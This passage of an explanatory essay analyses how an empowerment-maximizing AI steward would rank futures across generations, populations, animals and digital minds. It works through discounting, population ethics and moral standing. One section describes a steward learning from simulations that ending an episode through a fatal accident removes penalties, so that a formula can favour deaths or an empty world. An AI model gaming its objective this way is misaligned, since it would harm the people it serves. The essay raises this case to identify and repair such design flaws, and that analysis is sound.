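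Economists therefore tend to require only that swapping a finite number of generations makes no difference. In 1965 Peter Diamond showed that even this requirement conflicts with counting every such gain as an improvement if the ranking must also be continuous, meaning that small enough changes never reverse a strict preference. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and proved that no numerical score can satisfy the other two requirements.

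Their proof uses a family of futures, one for each number between 0 and 1. Helping one generation in any future must raise that future's score, so each future has an interval on the number line between its scores before and after the help. Because swapping generations makes no difference to the score, no two intervals can overlap. The number line has room for only countably many separate intervals, but the proof requires one for each of the uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1.

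The result matters for a steward that compares plans by their scores. Alcantud, in *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion*, finds an almost universal conflict between numerical scores and equality requirements such as the transfer principle, which counts moving power from a stronger generation to a weaker one as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham's formula can score an endless future if γ is below 1, but it then violates this principle. With γ = 0.99 a year, the score falls if one bit of power per person moves from people who have 5 bits today to the same number of people who have 1 bit in a thousand years.

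Basu and Mitra show in *Possibility Theorems for Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams Equitably* that numerical scores become possible again if one weakens the requirement about gains or restricts the futures to be ranked. A steward could restrict the futures by planning only up to a fixed date, but someone would have to choose that date, and nothing after it would count.

### What one generation owes the next

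With equal weights, people alive now may have to give up a great deal. Suppose again that everyone has 8 bits and that ξ and η are 1, but without discounting. The steward would leave everyone with no choice for 30 years to give everyone afterwards another 0.1 bits, if the benefit lasted at least about 114,000 years.

Maximin goes to the other extreme. In the 1970s the economist Robert Solow worked out what maximin would mean for saving. If a society starts poor and can grow, its first generation is the worst off. Saving would make that generation poorer still, and later generations can't pay it back. The first generation should therefore save only enough to keep up with population growth, and the society stays poor forever. If we measure the power of three generations in bits, maximin ranks (2, 2, 2) above (1.9, 4, 6). Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks the second path higher unless η is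 above about 16.

Rawls did not accept this result, so he didn't apply the difference principle between generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* credits him with the first systematic account, within a theory of justice, of what we owe to future people. His just savings principle has two stages, according to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*. In the first, each generation saves at a rate that suits its circumstances, until society can support just institutions. After that, a generation only has to preserve what those institutions need, and further saving is generous but not required. This requires less of the present generation than an undiscounted sum would, and it still lets a poor society grow.

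*A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity* proposes combining the two approaches in a measure that responds to the present, the future and the least advantaged. In a standard growth model, the best path under this measure includes a minimum standard of living that limits society's choices for part of the time.

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss comes closest to the language of empowerment. In her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations*, she argued that each generation should conserve the diversity of the natural and cultural resources it inherits, to avoid unduly restricting the options of later generations. Her principle concerns the range of options, so a generation can't satisfy it merely by making later people richer.

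### Using up a deposit

Suppose a steward controls a mineral deposit and has three possible plans for the next ten generations, which are equal in size and last 30 years each. If it mines only what people can recycle, everyone has 3 bits of power. If it uses up the deposit now, the first generation has 5 bits and the others have 2. If it uses up the deposit but invests all the proceeds, along with some of the first generation's own resources, in schools and machines, the first generation has 2.5 bits and the others have 4. The example is invented, and its penalties assume that ξ, η and ρ are all 1.

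| Rule | Keep | Use up | Invest | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits per person, no discount | 30 | 23 | 38.5 | Invest |
| Time formula, no discount (penalty) | 1.25 | 2.28 | 0.74 | Invest |
| Time formula, γ = 0.99 a year (penalty) | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.34 | Invest |
| Time formula, γ = 0.95 a year (penalty) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.19 | Use up |
| Maximin across generations (lowest bits) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Keep |

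Under the time formula, the steward invests if the discount rate is below roughly 2.7% a year and uses up the deposit if it is higher, even though using it up leaves nine out of ten generations worse off. Discounting also weakens Heitzig and Potham's constraint on long-term power. If everyone has 3 bits of power today, the constraint forbids using up the deposit when γ is 0.99 but permits it when γ is 0.95.

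Rawls's answer depends on how much power people need to sustain just institutions. If 3 bits are enough, keeping the deposit satisfies the principle and investing is optional. If they need 4, the first generation should save, though perhaps not at the rate this plan requires. If 2 are enough, even using up the deposit may be acceptable.

Brown Weiss's principle rules out using up the deposit without replacing it. It could allow investment if the new options substitute for the old ones, but a figure in bits can't establish that, because later people might have more options in total and still lack any substitute for the mineral. The economist John Hartwick showed that, under certain conditions, investing all the profits from an exhaustible resource in machines and other capital keeps consumption level for ever. One condition is that capital can replace the resource, which may be true of copper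 but is hardly true of a language or a species.

### A steward that acts for centuries

In most of these arguments, each generation decides how much to save. The investment plan works only if the second generation maintains the schools and machines, and the first generation can't ensure that. A steward that acts for centuries could, which would make saving more worthwhile, but the second generation would then lose the choice of doing something else with what it inherited. The figure of 4 bits should include that loss.

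The steward's own settings may last as long as its plans. Barrett and Schmidt warn that a very powerful general AI could lock in whatever goals or values it starts with. They also point out that future people can't vote or trade today. Whoever sets γ at the start would therefore be deciding for people who have no say. If a parliament discounts the future too heavily, a later parliament can discount it less.

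That is a reason to be more cautious about choices that nobody can undo. If the steward keeps the deposit because γ is wrong, a later generation can correct γ and still use the mineral, but correcting γ won't bring back a deposit that has been used up. Waiting also reduces the first generation's options, so the argument doesn't show that the steward should never use anything up. It favours waiting when the answer depends on a discount factor that people still dispute.

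The AI steward may also stop working before a long plan is finished. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it assume its chance of failing at each step is above 1 − γ, so that it avoids making people too dependent on it. With γ = 0.99 a year, it would have to plan as if it were more likely than not to fail within a century. It would then have a reason to teach people to run the schools and machines themselves, even if it could run them better.

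## People who may never be born

If the steward uses up the mineral deposit, people a century from now have 2 bits of power instead of 3. The comparison assumed that the same people would be alive either way, which is almost certainly false. The steward's choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it affects who exists, and perhaps how many people exist.

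### When nobody in particular loses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a different egg or sperm would have made a different person, so delaying a conception by even a split second very probably changes who is born. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. Even a steward that only changed a city's bus timetable would soon change who is born there.

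Suppose the steward uses up the deposit and Cara, born in 2150, has 2 bits. If the steward had kept it, Cara would not have existed, and somebody else would have had 3 bits. So neither Cara nor anyone else alive in 2150 has lost anything. This is the non-identity problem. A policy can leave future people with fewer options without leaving any particular person with fewer than they would otherwise have had. In Parfit's version, a community depletes its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves later people with a much lower quality of life. He thought the fall must count against the choice, but if "what is bad must be bad for someone", it is hard to say whom the choice harmed.

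The no-one-worse-off test lets the steward use up the deposit, because the first generation gains and nobody later has a baseline to fall below. The sum rule, maximin and the inequality-averse total avoid this problem because they compare levels of power regardless of who holds it. Thresholds avoid it too, because Cara can complain that 2 bits are too few for a decent life even if no other policy would have given her more. Some philosophers accept such complaints because they think a choice can wrong someone without making them worse off. The obvious reply is that Cara's life is worth having and she would not have existed under any other policy.

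### One more person

When the number of people changes, the rules that ignore identity start to rank outcomes differently. Suppose Ann and Ben have 4 bits of empowerment each, and a third person, Leo, would have 2 bits if he were born. His birth would not reduce Ann's or Ben's empowerment.

| Rule | Without Leo (4, 4) | With Leo (4, 4, 2) | Leo's birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 8 | 10 | Better |
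| Average power | 4 | 3.3 | Worse |
| Maximin | 4 | 2 | Worse |
| Inequality-averse total, ξ = 1 | 3 | 1.4 | Worse |
| Threshold of 1 bit | Everyone reaches it | Everyone reaches it | Allowed |
| Threshold of 3 bits | Everyone reaches it | Leo falls short | Ruled out |
| No one worse off | Nobody loses | Nobody loses | Allowed |

(These figures, and the others in this section that have no named source, follow from the published formulas.)

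Leo would have four options, and nobody would have fewer because of him, yet his birth would lower the score under several rules. The average and maximin scores would fall because he would have less power than Ann and Ben. If he had 5 bits instead, he would be the most powerful person in the world. The average would then rise and the maximin score would stay the same, but the inequality-averse total, P, would still fall from 3 to about 2.7.

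The sum rule has the opposite tendency. Leo's birth would still count as an improvement if raising him reduced Ann's and Ben's empowerment by 0.9 bits each, because the total would rise from 8 to 8.2 bits.

### Why an empty world scores best

P falls because every person on the list adds a penalty above zero. Ann and Ben's penalties add up to 1/8, and Leo adds another 1/4. If Ben drops off the list, P rises from 3 to 4. If everyone drops off, the total penalty is zero and P is infinite.

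The disempowerment focus axiom gives a person with unlimited power a penalty of zero. A person who doesn't exist also adds no penalty, so the formula treats the two alike.

The effects appear even when many people remain. With ξ = 1, halving the population raises P by 1 bit, as much as doubling everyone's options. Heitzig and Potham's constraint on long-term power has the same flaw if the steward updates the list as people are born. Growth from 8 to 10 billion people would breach the constraint unless everyone also gained about 0.32 bits.

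Heitzig and Potham do not recommend any of this. Their model takes the set of people as given, so someone who dies stays in it. If Ben dies and has 0 bits from then on, P falls from 3 to about −0.1, so the steward has a strong reason to keep him alive. They say only that problems with population ethics and with who counts as human are likely to arise in very large contexts, and they leave them open.

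A steward that acts for centuries can't leave these questions open, because its list will need to include people who don't exist yet. Suppose it lists Leo before he is born, with an empowerment of 0 bits. P then rises from about −0.2 before his birth to 1.4 after it, so his birth counts as a large gain. The same birth counted as a large loss when the steward listed only living people, though the list is the only difference between the two cases.

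### When the modelled future ends

The time formula has a similar gap. Under one of its axioms, adding a final step at which everyone has unlimited power must not change the result, so time after the model ends counts as though everyone were all-powerful.

Suppose Ann and Ben would keep their 4 bits for a very long time, with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.99. Counting from the next step, there are three ways the steward's model might continue:

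- Life goes on as before, and the penalties add up to about 12.5.
- Ann and Ben both die, but the model runs on with both still listed at 0 bits. The penalties add up to about 200.
- The model stops at the next step, which it records as leaving both with no choice. The penalty is 2.

The third figure makes stopping look better than carrying on. With these settings, ending the model looks like a gain whenever people have less than about 6.6 bits each. If γ is 0.999, this limit rises to about 10 bits, so a steward that cares more about the distant future is more inclined to end it.

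The danger can arise in practice because simulations often end an episode when a character dies. A steward trained on such a model could learn that a fatal accident ends the penalties. Designers can prevent this by running every plan to the same date and keeping the dead on the list. This repair is simple but must be made in the world model, because the mistake isn't visible in the formula.

### What philosophers have proved

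Parfit's repugnant conclusion is the best-known objection to adding up wellbeing across populations of different sizes. Adding implies that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The sum rule has a similar implication for power. A thousand people with 8 bits each have 8,000 bits in total, and a hundred thousand people with 0.1 bits each have 10,000, so under this rule the steward should prefer the larger population. Someone with 0.1 bits might control only a two-setting switch that does what they intend about 68% of the time.

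Adding bits also has a problem that adding wellbeing doesn't, because a miserable life lowers total wellbeing but a person with no choice at all adds 0 bits. The steward could add a million such people to the larger population without changing the total number of bits.

It is difficult to avoid the repugnant conclusion without rejecting something else that seems obvious. Parfit's mere addition paradox shows why. We can restate it in bits:

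1. Start with 1,000 people who have 8 bits each, and add 99,000 who have 0.01 bits each. Nobody loses, so this seems no worse.
2. Now give all 100,000 people 0.1 bits each. This makes them equal and raises the total from 8,990 bits to 10,000, so it seems better.
3. The large population with 0.1 bits each must then be better than the original thousand.

P avoids the repugnant conclusion because it counts every added person as a loss, so the first step fails under P. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that the same conflict between accepting mere addition and avoiding the repugnant conclusion arises for a broad class of rules in which the value of an extra person depends on how many people there already are.

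Rejecting mere addition leads to what philosophers call the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. With ξ = 1, P ranks adding one person with no choice above adding 257 people who have 256 options each.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that no cleverer formula will remove all such problems. He published one theorem in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). A later version, which Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves from weaker assumptions, uses five conditions:

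- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of poor ones matters at least as much as a slight gain for one other person.
- Raising enough worse-off people to just below the top can make up for a slight loss to one person at the top.
- For some number of bad lives, adding any number of good lives instead would be at least as good.
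- Some group of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Total utilitarianism violates the last one, and maximin violates the second because it lets the slightest gain for the worst-off person outweigh everything else.

The theorem doesn't automatically apply to power, because it requires lives that are bad for the people living them, and power measured in bits can't be negative. A newborn baby has almost no power but may have a good life. Someone would first have to choose a level of power below which an extra life counts as a bad addition. P would then break the fourth condition, because adding enough people with 8 bits is always worse than adding any given number with none.

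One possible escape is to reject the assumption that slight steps connect any two levels of wellbeing. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Thornley notes that without this assumption, a ranking that gives some levels absolute priority over others can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions. Thornley also offers a new theorem that doesn't need the assumption. The escape looks weak for power anyway, because 800 steps of a hundredth of a bit lead from no choice to 256 options.

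*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies results of this kind to AI objectives. According to its subtitle, a very general AI system should not have a utility function. That seems too quick, since a system without a utility function still has to choose between populations, and its choices can violate the same conditions.

Another response is to stop treating the repugnant conclusion as disqualifying. Spears (2021) summarizes a statement by 29 philosophers, economists and demographers that avoiding it "is not a necessary condition" for a minimally adequate approach to population ethics. Some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but not troubled by it, and others think it makes no sense. Readers complained that the statement offered little new argument and relied on its signatories' reputations. Still, it shows that experts no longer agree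 that a rule must be rejected if it implies the conclusion. The statement is a weaker defense of summing bits than of total utilitarianism, because the people in Parfit's large population have lives worth living, and someone with 0.1 bits might not.

### Choosing a level for people who don't exist

The two lists that led to opposite verdicts on Leo are extreme cases of one method, in which the steward keeps a fixed list of possible people and treats each one who doesn't exist as having k bits. Listing the unborn at 0 bits means k = 0, and leaving them off is equivalent to making k infinite. A birth improves the total penalty exactly when the new person would have more than k bits.

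Economists call k a critical level. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed one for adding up utility in 1984, and for bits the rule is

W = Σ (Eᵢ − k)

where the sum runs over the people who exist. Leo's birth is an improvement if k is 1 and a loss if k is 3.

Setting k at 0 gives births too much weight. With the inequality-averse total and ξ = 1, the steward would reduce Ann and Ben each from 4 bits to 1.2, or from 16 options to about two, to bring Leo into existence.

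A somewhat higher critical level still leads to a form of the repugnant conclusion. With k = 1, the critical-level sum ranks about 70,000 people with 1.1 bits each above a thousand with 8. In the inequality-averse version, only about 14,800 are needed, because power beyond the first few bits counts for so little. Inequality aversion therefore makes this problem worse, although it protected people well when the population was fixed.

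A high critical level brings back the sadistic conclusion. With k = 3, adding one person with no choice lowers the critical-level sum by 3, while adding four people with 2 bits each lowers it by 4, so adding the person with no choice ranks as better.

How the records describe people's goals also matters far more. If k is 3, listing four versions of every evening out raises Leo from 2 bits to 4, which changes his birth from a loss to a gain.

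Long lists also cause a problem because Heitzig and Potham's steward chooses among actions with probabilities that depend on the ratio of their penalties. If the list includes a million people who will never be born, at 0 bits each, Ann's death raises the total penalty by less than one part in a million, so the steward would be almost as likely to let her die as to save her. The critical-level sum avoids this, but its total can be negative, so the logarithm in P no longer works and the time formula needs to be reworked.

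### Counting only people who will exist anyway

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. A steward could follow this by counting only people who will exist whatever it does. Leo's birth would then be neither good nor bad in itself, but it would be bad if it left Ann and Ben with half a bit less empowerment each.

Counting only people who would exist under every plan fails in the case of the deposit, although many people find the view attractive. Almost nobody alive in 2150 would exist under every plan, so the steward could ignore almost everyone alive then. The view also gives no reason against creating people who would have no choices.

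A weaker version says that adding a person whose level falls within some range leaves the world exactly as good as before. The philosopher John Broome showed that this leads to a contradiction. If (4, 4, 2) and (4, 4, 3) are each exactly as good as (4, 4), they must be as good as each other. But (4, 4, 3) is better, because the third person has more and nobody has less.

Philosophers who want to keep part of Narveson's view often defend an asymmetry, on which there is a reason not to create a miserable person but no reason to create a happy one. A steward who accepted this would count the birth of someone with too little power as a loss, but would never count a birth as a gain. Every child has some chance of ending up with almost no power, and nothing would offset that chance, so the steward would have a reason to discourage every birth.

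In a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), M. A. Roberts gives a reason to care who people are. Her argument repeatedly adds a person and then swaps two people's positions. For example, suppose Ann and Ben start at 4 bits each. Leo joins them at 2 bits and swaps places with Ann, then another person joins at 2 bits and swaps places with Ben. The sum rule counts each addition as a gain and, because it is anonymous, each swap as neutral. By the end, Ann and Ben have each lost 2 bits to people who needn't have existed. Roberts concludes that unrestricted anonymity must be false. Her objection has force here, but anonymity also keeps favouritism out of the formula, so a steward that gave it up would need another safeguard.

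### Forbidding the steward to kill or to prevent births

Designers could keep the formula and add a rule that the steward may never kill anyone or prevent a birth. The ban on killing is easy to defend, since it blocks the most frightening way of raising P.

The ban on preventing births is much less clear. Free contraception gives people more control over their lives and leads to fewer births, and educating girls often does the same. If "preventing" covers these policies, the ban forbids some of the most empowering things a steward could do. If it covers only force and deception, the steward can still lower the birth rate by building small flats or scheduling more evening work, and P rewards it for doing so. The sum rule would need the opposite ban, on pressing people to have children.

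A better version protects people's choice about whether to have a child, which is one of the most important options they have. The steward could leave the decision to them and take no credit or blame for the number of births that result. But their decisions can affect other people's options. In Roussos and Bowman's volume, Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera argue that justice between generations may limit the right to have more children than are needed to replace the present population, because larger families now may leave later people less opportunity to have children.

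### Who could speak for the unborn

Future people can't object to any of these choices, so somebody would have to object for them. In the same volume, Arrhenius considers an ideal version of this arrangement. He starts from the principle that everyone a decision affects should have a say in proportion to their stake in it, and imagines that each possible future person has a "guardian angel", a proxy who votes for whatever is best for that person.

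The result depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Arrhenius shows that if it can, and each proxy's vote is weighted by the wellbeing the person would have, the vote ranks futures exactly as total utilitarianism does. He adds that similar results should hold for other measures that have a true zero and allow comparison between people. If bits qualify, proxies for 100,000 people with 0.1 bits each would outvote proxies for 1,000 people with 8 bits each, by 10,000 to 8,000, and could outvote the living as well.

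If existing can't be better or worse than never existing, people who would live in only one of the futures have nothing at stake. Their proxies abstain, and the people who exist either way decide. Since most future people's existence depends on the choice, those who decide are mostly people alive now.

So representation doesn't avoid the dispute about population, because the voting weights already contain an answer to it. Arrhenius notes that influence could take the form of a veto, a right to make proposals or a place in the discussion instead of votes. For a steward, a limited veto seems the most promising of these. A proxy for whoever turns out to exist could block irreversible losses, such as using up the deposit without a substitute, but would have no say over how many people should exist. The proxy would have to be independent of the steward, because a steward that appointed the proxy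 could count on its agreement.

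## Whether animals and digital minds should count

A proxy for future people can assume that their needs will be roughly like ours. A proxy for a cow or a copy of an AI system can assume much less, and must first show that it has moral standing, meaning that it counts in its own right when the steward ranks outcomes. In every calculation so far, only people have had moral standing.

The measure of empowerment doesn't help with this decision, because it applies to almost anything that acts and senses. Klyubin and colleagues gave the examples of money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. A thermostat that can turn a reliable heater on or off, and whose sensor registers the difference, has 1 bit of empowerment, as much as Ann has when she alone controls the staircase light. Nearly everyone would exclude the thermostat,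 but they need a reason other than its empowerment.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the designers of an AI system meant to follow society's combined ethical views can't leave it to the system to decide who counts. They must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). If they tell the system to ask everyone concerned whether cows should have a say, they have already decided who is concerned. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

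The argument applies equally to a steward that combines individuals' power instead of their views. Power may be easier to measure, since an observer can't ask a cow for its views but can study what it is able to do and perceive.

### Four tests of standing

| Test | Who passes | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Beings that can have good or bad experiences | Insects, because the evidence is thin |
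| Agency | Beings that pursue goals or deliberate | Newborn babies, who may fail |
| Species membership | Humans | A digital copy of a human mind, which fails |
| Social relationship | Beings that share our lives | A whale that nobody has ever met |

Philosophers disagree, even in principle, about whether sentience is the right basis for moral standing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that many think some kind of consciousness is enough for standing, others think it is necessary, and still others deny both. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) questions whether a conscious being must also be able to feel good or bad. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions a stake in one's own continued existence as another possible basis. And if panpsychism is true, everything is conscious, so a test that requires only consciousness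 would give standing even to a thermostat.

Agency seems to fit empowerment better, because options are useful only to something that can choose among them. But demanding definitions of agency exclude too much. Baum describes a proposal by Hubbard to give AI systems legal standing if they have complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits. A baby would fail to meet at least two of these criteria. Baum thinks moral standing should require less than legal standing, which implies some ability to function in court.

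Species membership is the easiest test to apply, but it is also the hardest to justify. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of. Anyone who accepts this principle must also count a faithful digital copy of Ann.

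A social test makes standing depend on how a being fits into our lives. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a relational framework of this kind for people's dealings with AI. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states already help their own citizens before needier foreigners, which presumably assumes a similar principle. A social test wouldn't exclude digital minds, though, because an AI assistant may be closer to us than a human stranger on another continent. It's plausible that we owe more to those we have relationships with, but the lack of a relationship with a whale is a poor reason to decide that it doesn't count.

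### Including everyone who might be sentient

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. Moret extends AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a superintelligent system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. Moret wants the system to take into account the idealized wishes of animals and digital minds as well.

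Moret argues mainly by analogy. If designers consulted only men, or only the head of the company that built the system, those people might, on reflection, care about everyone else, but nobody left out should have to rely on that. Moret thinks sentient nonhumans are in the same position, and that factory farming gives more reason to doubt that humans would look after them. A system guided only by human wishes might spread wild animals to other planets, or run simulations full of suffering minds.

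Moret consults beings' wishes, whereas our steward counts their options, but Moret's rule about whom to include carries over easily. The rule is good for avoiding cruelty but less useful for aggregation, because it determines which beings to include without indicating how much each should count.

Moret also has doubts about trying the proposal in practice. A system that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to recognize their suffering. Pushing for the proposal against people who want a system that counts only humans might provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

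### A threshold for each form of life

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum extends her list of capabilities to all sentient animals, without ranking the animals by how closely they resemble humans. In *Martha Nussbaum's Case for Animal Rights*, an interview with McCordick, she explains that each kind of animal would have its own list, with a reasonable threshold for each capability. Much of the human list carries over, including life, health, bodily integrity and play, but the details differ. An elephant needs a herd led by a matriarch, a dolphin a pod of some 35 to 40 others, and some animals live alone.

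An animal can fall below its threshold without feeling pain. Nussbaum's example is a 2016 ruling against a US Navy sonar programme whose noise delayed whales' migration and reproduction. The court treated these delays as harms even though nobody had shown physical pain.

A steward would therefore have to learn what each kind of animal does with its life before it could protect that animal's options. Empowerment could help with part of this, because a hen in a yard can bring about many more different results than a hen in a cage. But empowerment doesn't measure suffering. If a vet sedates a pig in severe pain, the pig's empowerment falls to zero for an hour, so the measure counts the treatment as a loss and doesn't count the pain. It also leaves out people's pain, but people can often use their options to get help. For an animal that can't, measuring suffering is usually more urgent than measuring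 empowerment.

### Predators and prey

Thresholds for different species can conflict, since a wolf's form of life includes hunting and a deer's requires not being eaten. In *A Peopled Wilderness*, published in The New York Review of Books, Nussbaum asks whether humans could have a responsibility to limit predation, and calls her conclusions tentative. According to Undark's *The Case Against Animal Individualism* (2023), she wants sentient animals to have the chance to live free of suffering caused by predators as well as by people, but is wary of large-scale interference.

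Suppose a wolf has 5 bits when it hunts and 2 when the steward fences it in and feeds it. When it hunts, it kills twelve deer a year that have 4 bits each. Fencing the wolf takes 3 bits from it and saves the deer 48, so the fence is better under the sum rule. It is also better under the inequality-averse total with ξ = 1, and under maximin if the steward keeps dead deer on its list at 0 bits. The fence fails the no-one-worse-off test if the baseline is the status quo, because the wolf would lose bits.

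These invented figures cover only one year. Without wolves, the deer might multiply, strip the forest and starve in larger numbers than the wolves would have killed. The steward would then have to limit deer births, and would soon be managing every species in the forest. Not knowing what such effects would be is a good reason to leave predators alone, but that reason is weaker for a steward that could predict them well.

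Nussbaum's definition of injustice makes this more awkward. She says injustice involves "wrongful thwarting, whether negligent or deliberate," as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed*. A steward that could safely save the deer and did nothing might be negligent, even though the wolf isn't.

Perry Link, a reader of the essay, raised a similar problem about spraying for tsetse flies, a remedy the essay mentions. Spraying helps the animals that the flies attack but harms the flies, and Link asked what justifies helping one species by harming another. Someone could answer that the flies aren't sentient. If they are, the thresholds alone don't settle the matter, and the number of individuals affected starts to seem relevant.

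### What ten quintillion insects do to each rule

There are about 10¹⁹ insects. Suppose that each has 1 bit of power, and that 8 billion people have 8 bits each. (These levels are invented, and the results follow from the formulas.)

| Rule | Humanity | Insects | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule (total bits) | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ | Insects, by about 160 million to 1 |
| Inequality-averse total, ξ = 1 (penalty) | 3.1 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | Insects, by about 160 billion to 1 |
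| Maximin (lowest level) | 8 | 1 | Only insects matter |

Under the sum rule, the steward could take every choice away from every human if this gave each insect more than 6.4 billionths of a bit. Under the inequality-averse total, 2.3 billionths would be enough, because the rule that protects weak people from strong ones also protects insects from people, and almost every insect is weaker than almost every person.

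Maximin ignores how many beings of each kind there are, but it may be even stranger. The steward's policy would depend only on the simplest creature counted, so if mites have less power than ants, the steward would try to empower the mites. Even under leximin, the steward might have to consider quintillions of insects before it reached a person.

Raising ξ protects people's last choices but does little to protect their other choices. With ξ = 64, no gain to all the insects together could justify taking one person's last bit. But the steward would still reduce everyone on Earth from 256 options to about three if this gave a single insect another tenth of a bit.

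Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reach a similar result for welfare. If we owe beings concern in proportion to their capacity for good and bad experiences, and an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity, then insects' combined interests vastly outweigh ours. The philosopher Jeff Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the related implication that creating quadrillions of happy insects would be better than creating billions of happy people.

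In a separate post, *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), Schwitzgebel shows that insect pleasure can outweigh human pleasure even if we doubt that insects have minds. The example, from a novel by Ned Beauman, is an insect bred to feel nothing but joy. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that it feels anything, and that if it does, its whole life contains a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. If producing 100 million of these insects costs as much as keeping one person alive for a day, spending the money on the insects still produces more expected pleasure. Schwitzgebel puts the insects' advantage at a thousand to one, though the stated figures multiply to ten thousand.

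The sum rule would also favour breeding insects, provided they had any power. The inequality-averse total has the opposite fault, as it does with people. A steward that stopped counting insects once they died could raise P from about −62 to −25 by exterminating them all.

### Caps, species scales and moral weights

One way to fix this is to cap each group's total weight. The steward might give all insects together the same weight as all people, however many insects there are. That stops insects from outweighing everyone else, but the result depends on how designers define the groups. If they capped twenty kinds of insect separately, people would have only one twenty-first of the total weight. Baum describes the same problem in human politics, where election results can depend on how officials draw the districts, and each US state has two senators regardless of its population.

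Another fix is to measure each being's power as a share of what is normal for its kind, which is similar to Nussbaum's thresholds. This helps with maximin because an ant that can do everything ants normally do scores 100%, so it no longer ranks below a prisoner just for being an ant. The measure also keeps the steward's attention on disabled people, because it compares them with other humans.

In totals, however, the species scale makes insects outweigh people by even more. A person with 8 bits originally counted eight times as much as an insect with 1 bit, but on this scale they count equally if both are fully empowered for their kind. The insects' advantage therefore grows from 160 million to one to 1.25 billion to one. The scale also has no obvious meaning for AI systems. Their designers could build a mind capable of only one choice, give it that choice, and call it fully empowered.

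A more direct approach is to use moral weights, where the steward multiplies each insect's bits or penalty by some number w below 1. Humanity outweighs the insects under the sum rule if w is less than about one in 160 million, and under the inequality-averse total if it is less than one in 160 billion. At a weight of one millionth, which matches Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's figure, insects far outweigh humanity under both rules. Multiplying that weight by a one-in-a-thousand chance that insects are sentient lowers w to one billionth. Humanity then outweighs the insects by about 6 to 1 under the sum rule, but the insects still outweigh humanity by 160 to 1 under the inequality-averse total.

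Nobody knows the right weight for an animal or a digital mind to within a factor of a thousand, so a steward that relied on such a weight would be basing enormous decisions on a guess. Unequal weights also violate the anonymity requirement. That may be acceptable between a person and an ant, but once weights are allowed, designers could also give some people more weight than others.

A more cautious approach is to protect animals without counting them in the total. The steward could refuse to cage or injure any creature that might be sentient, except to prevent something much worse, and rank the remaining options by human power. Baum's example of robots that manage livestock shows why the protection matters. Robots that learned their values only from people might continue the cruelty of factory farms, or worsen it if they replaced farmhands who had some sympathy for the animals. This protection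 wouldn't settle whether the steward should save the deer, and Moret would object that it gives animals second-class status, but it avoids having to decide how much an ant counts relative to a human.

### Minds that get more from less

Digital minds could swamp people too, and they might do it while being our intellectual equals. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish a super-beneficiary, which gets far more wellbeing from resources than any human, from a super-patient, whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status. The utility monster is roughly a super-beneficiary. They list nine ways in which a digital mind might become one, and several also apply to power:

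- Software is quick and cheap to copy, so digital minds could outnumber people within a fraction of a human lifetime.
- They may cost much less to keep. If the energy that sustains a person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a steward would get 120 months of digital life for one month of human life.
- They could think thousands of times faster. The limit on a mind's bits rises with the number of choices it makes, so a digital mind's limit over an hour could be thousands of times a person's.

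Other ways of increasing a digital mind's welfare would do less to increase its power. Designers could give the mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. This would raise its satisfaction with almost no resources, but it wouldn't give the mind more options. Neither would intense pleasure.

The size of minds also matters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if welfare grows more slowly with size than the cost of building a mind, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones do. A human-sized mind would be the best choice only by coincidence. The same reasoning applies to empowerment measured in bits. If a mind has one option for each unit of hardware, a mind with 1,024 units has 10 bits. The same hardware could instead run 512 minds with 2 units and 1 bit each, for a total of 512 bits,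 so a steward that maximized the total would build the smaller minds.

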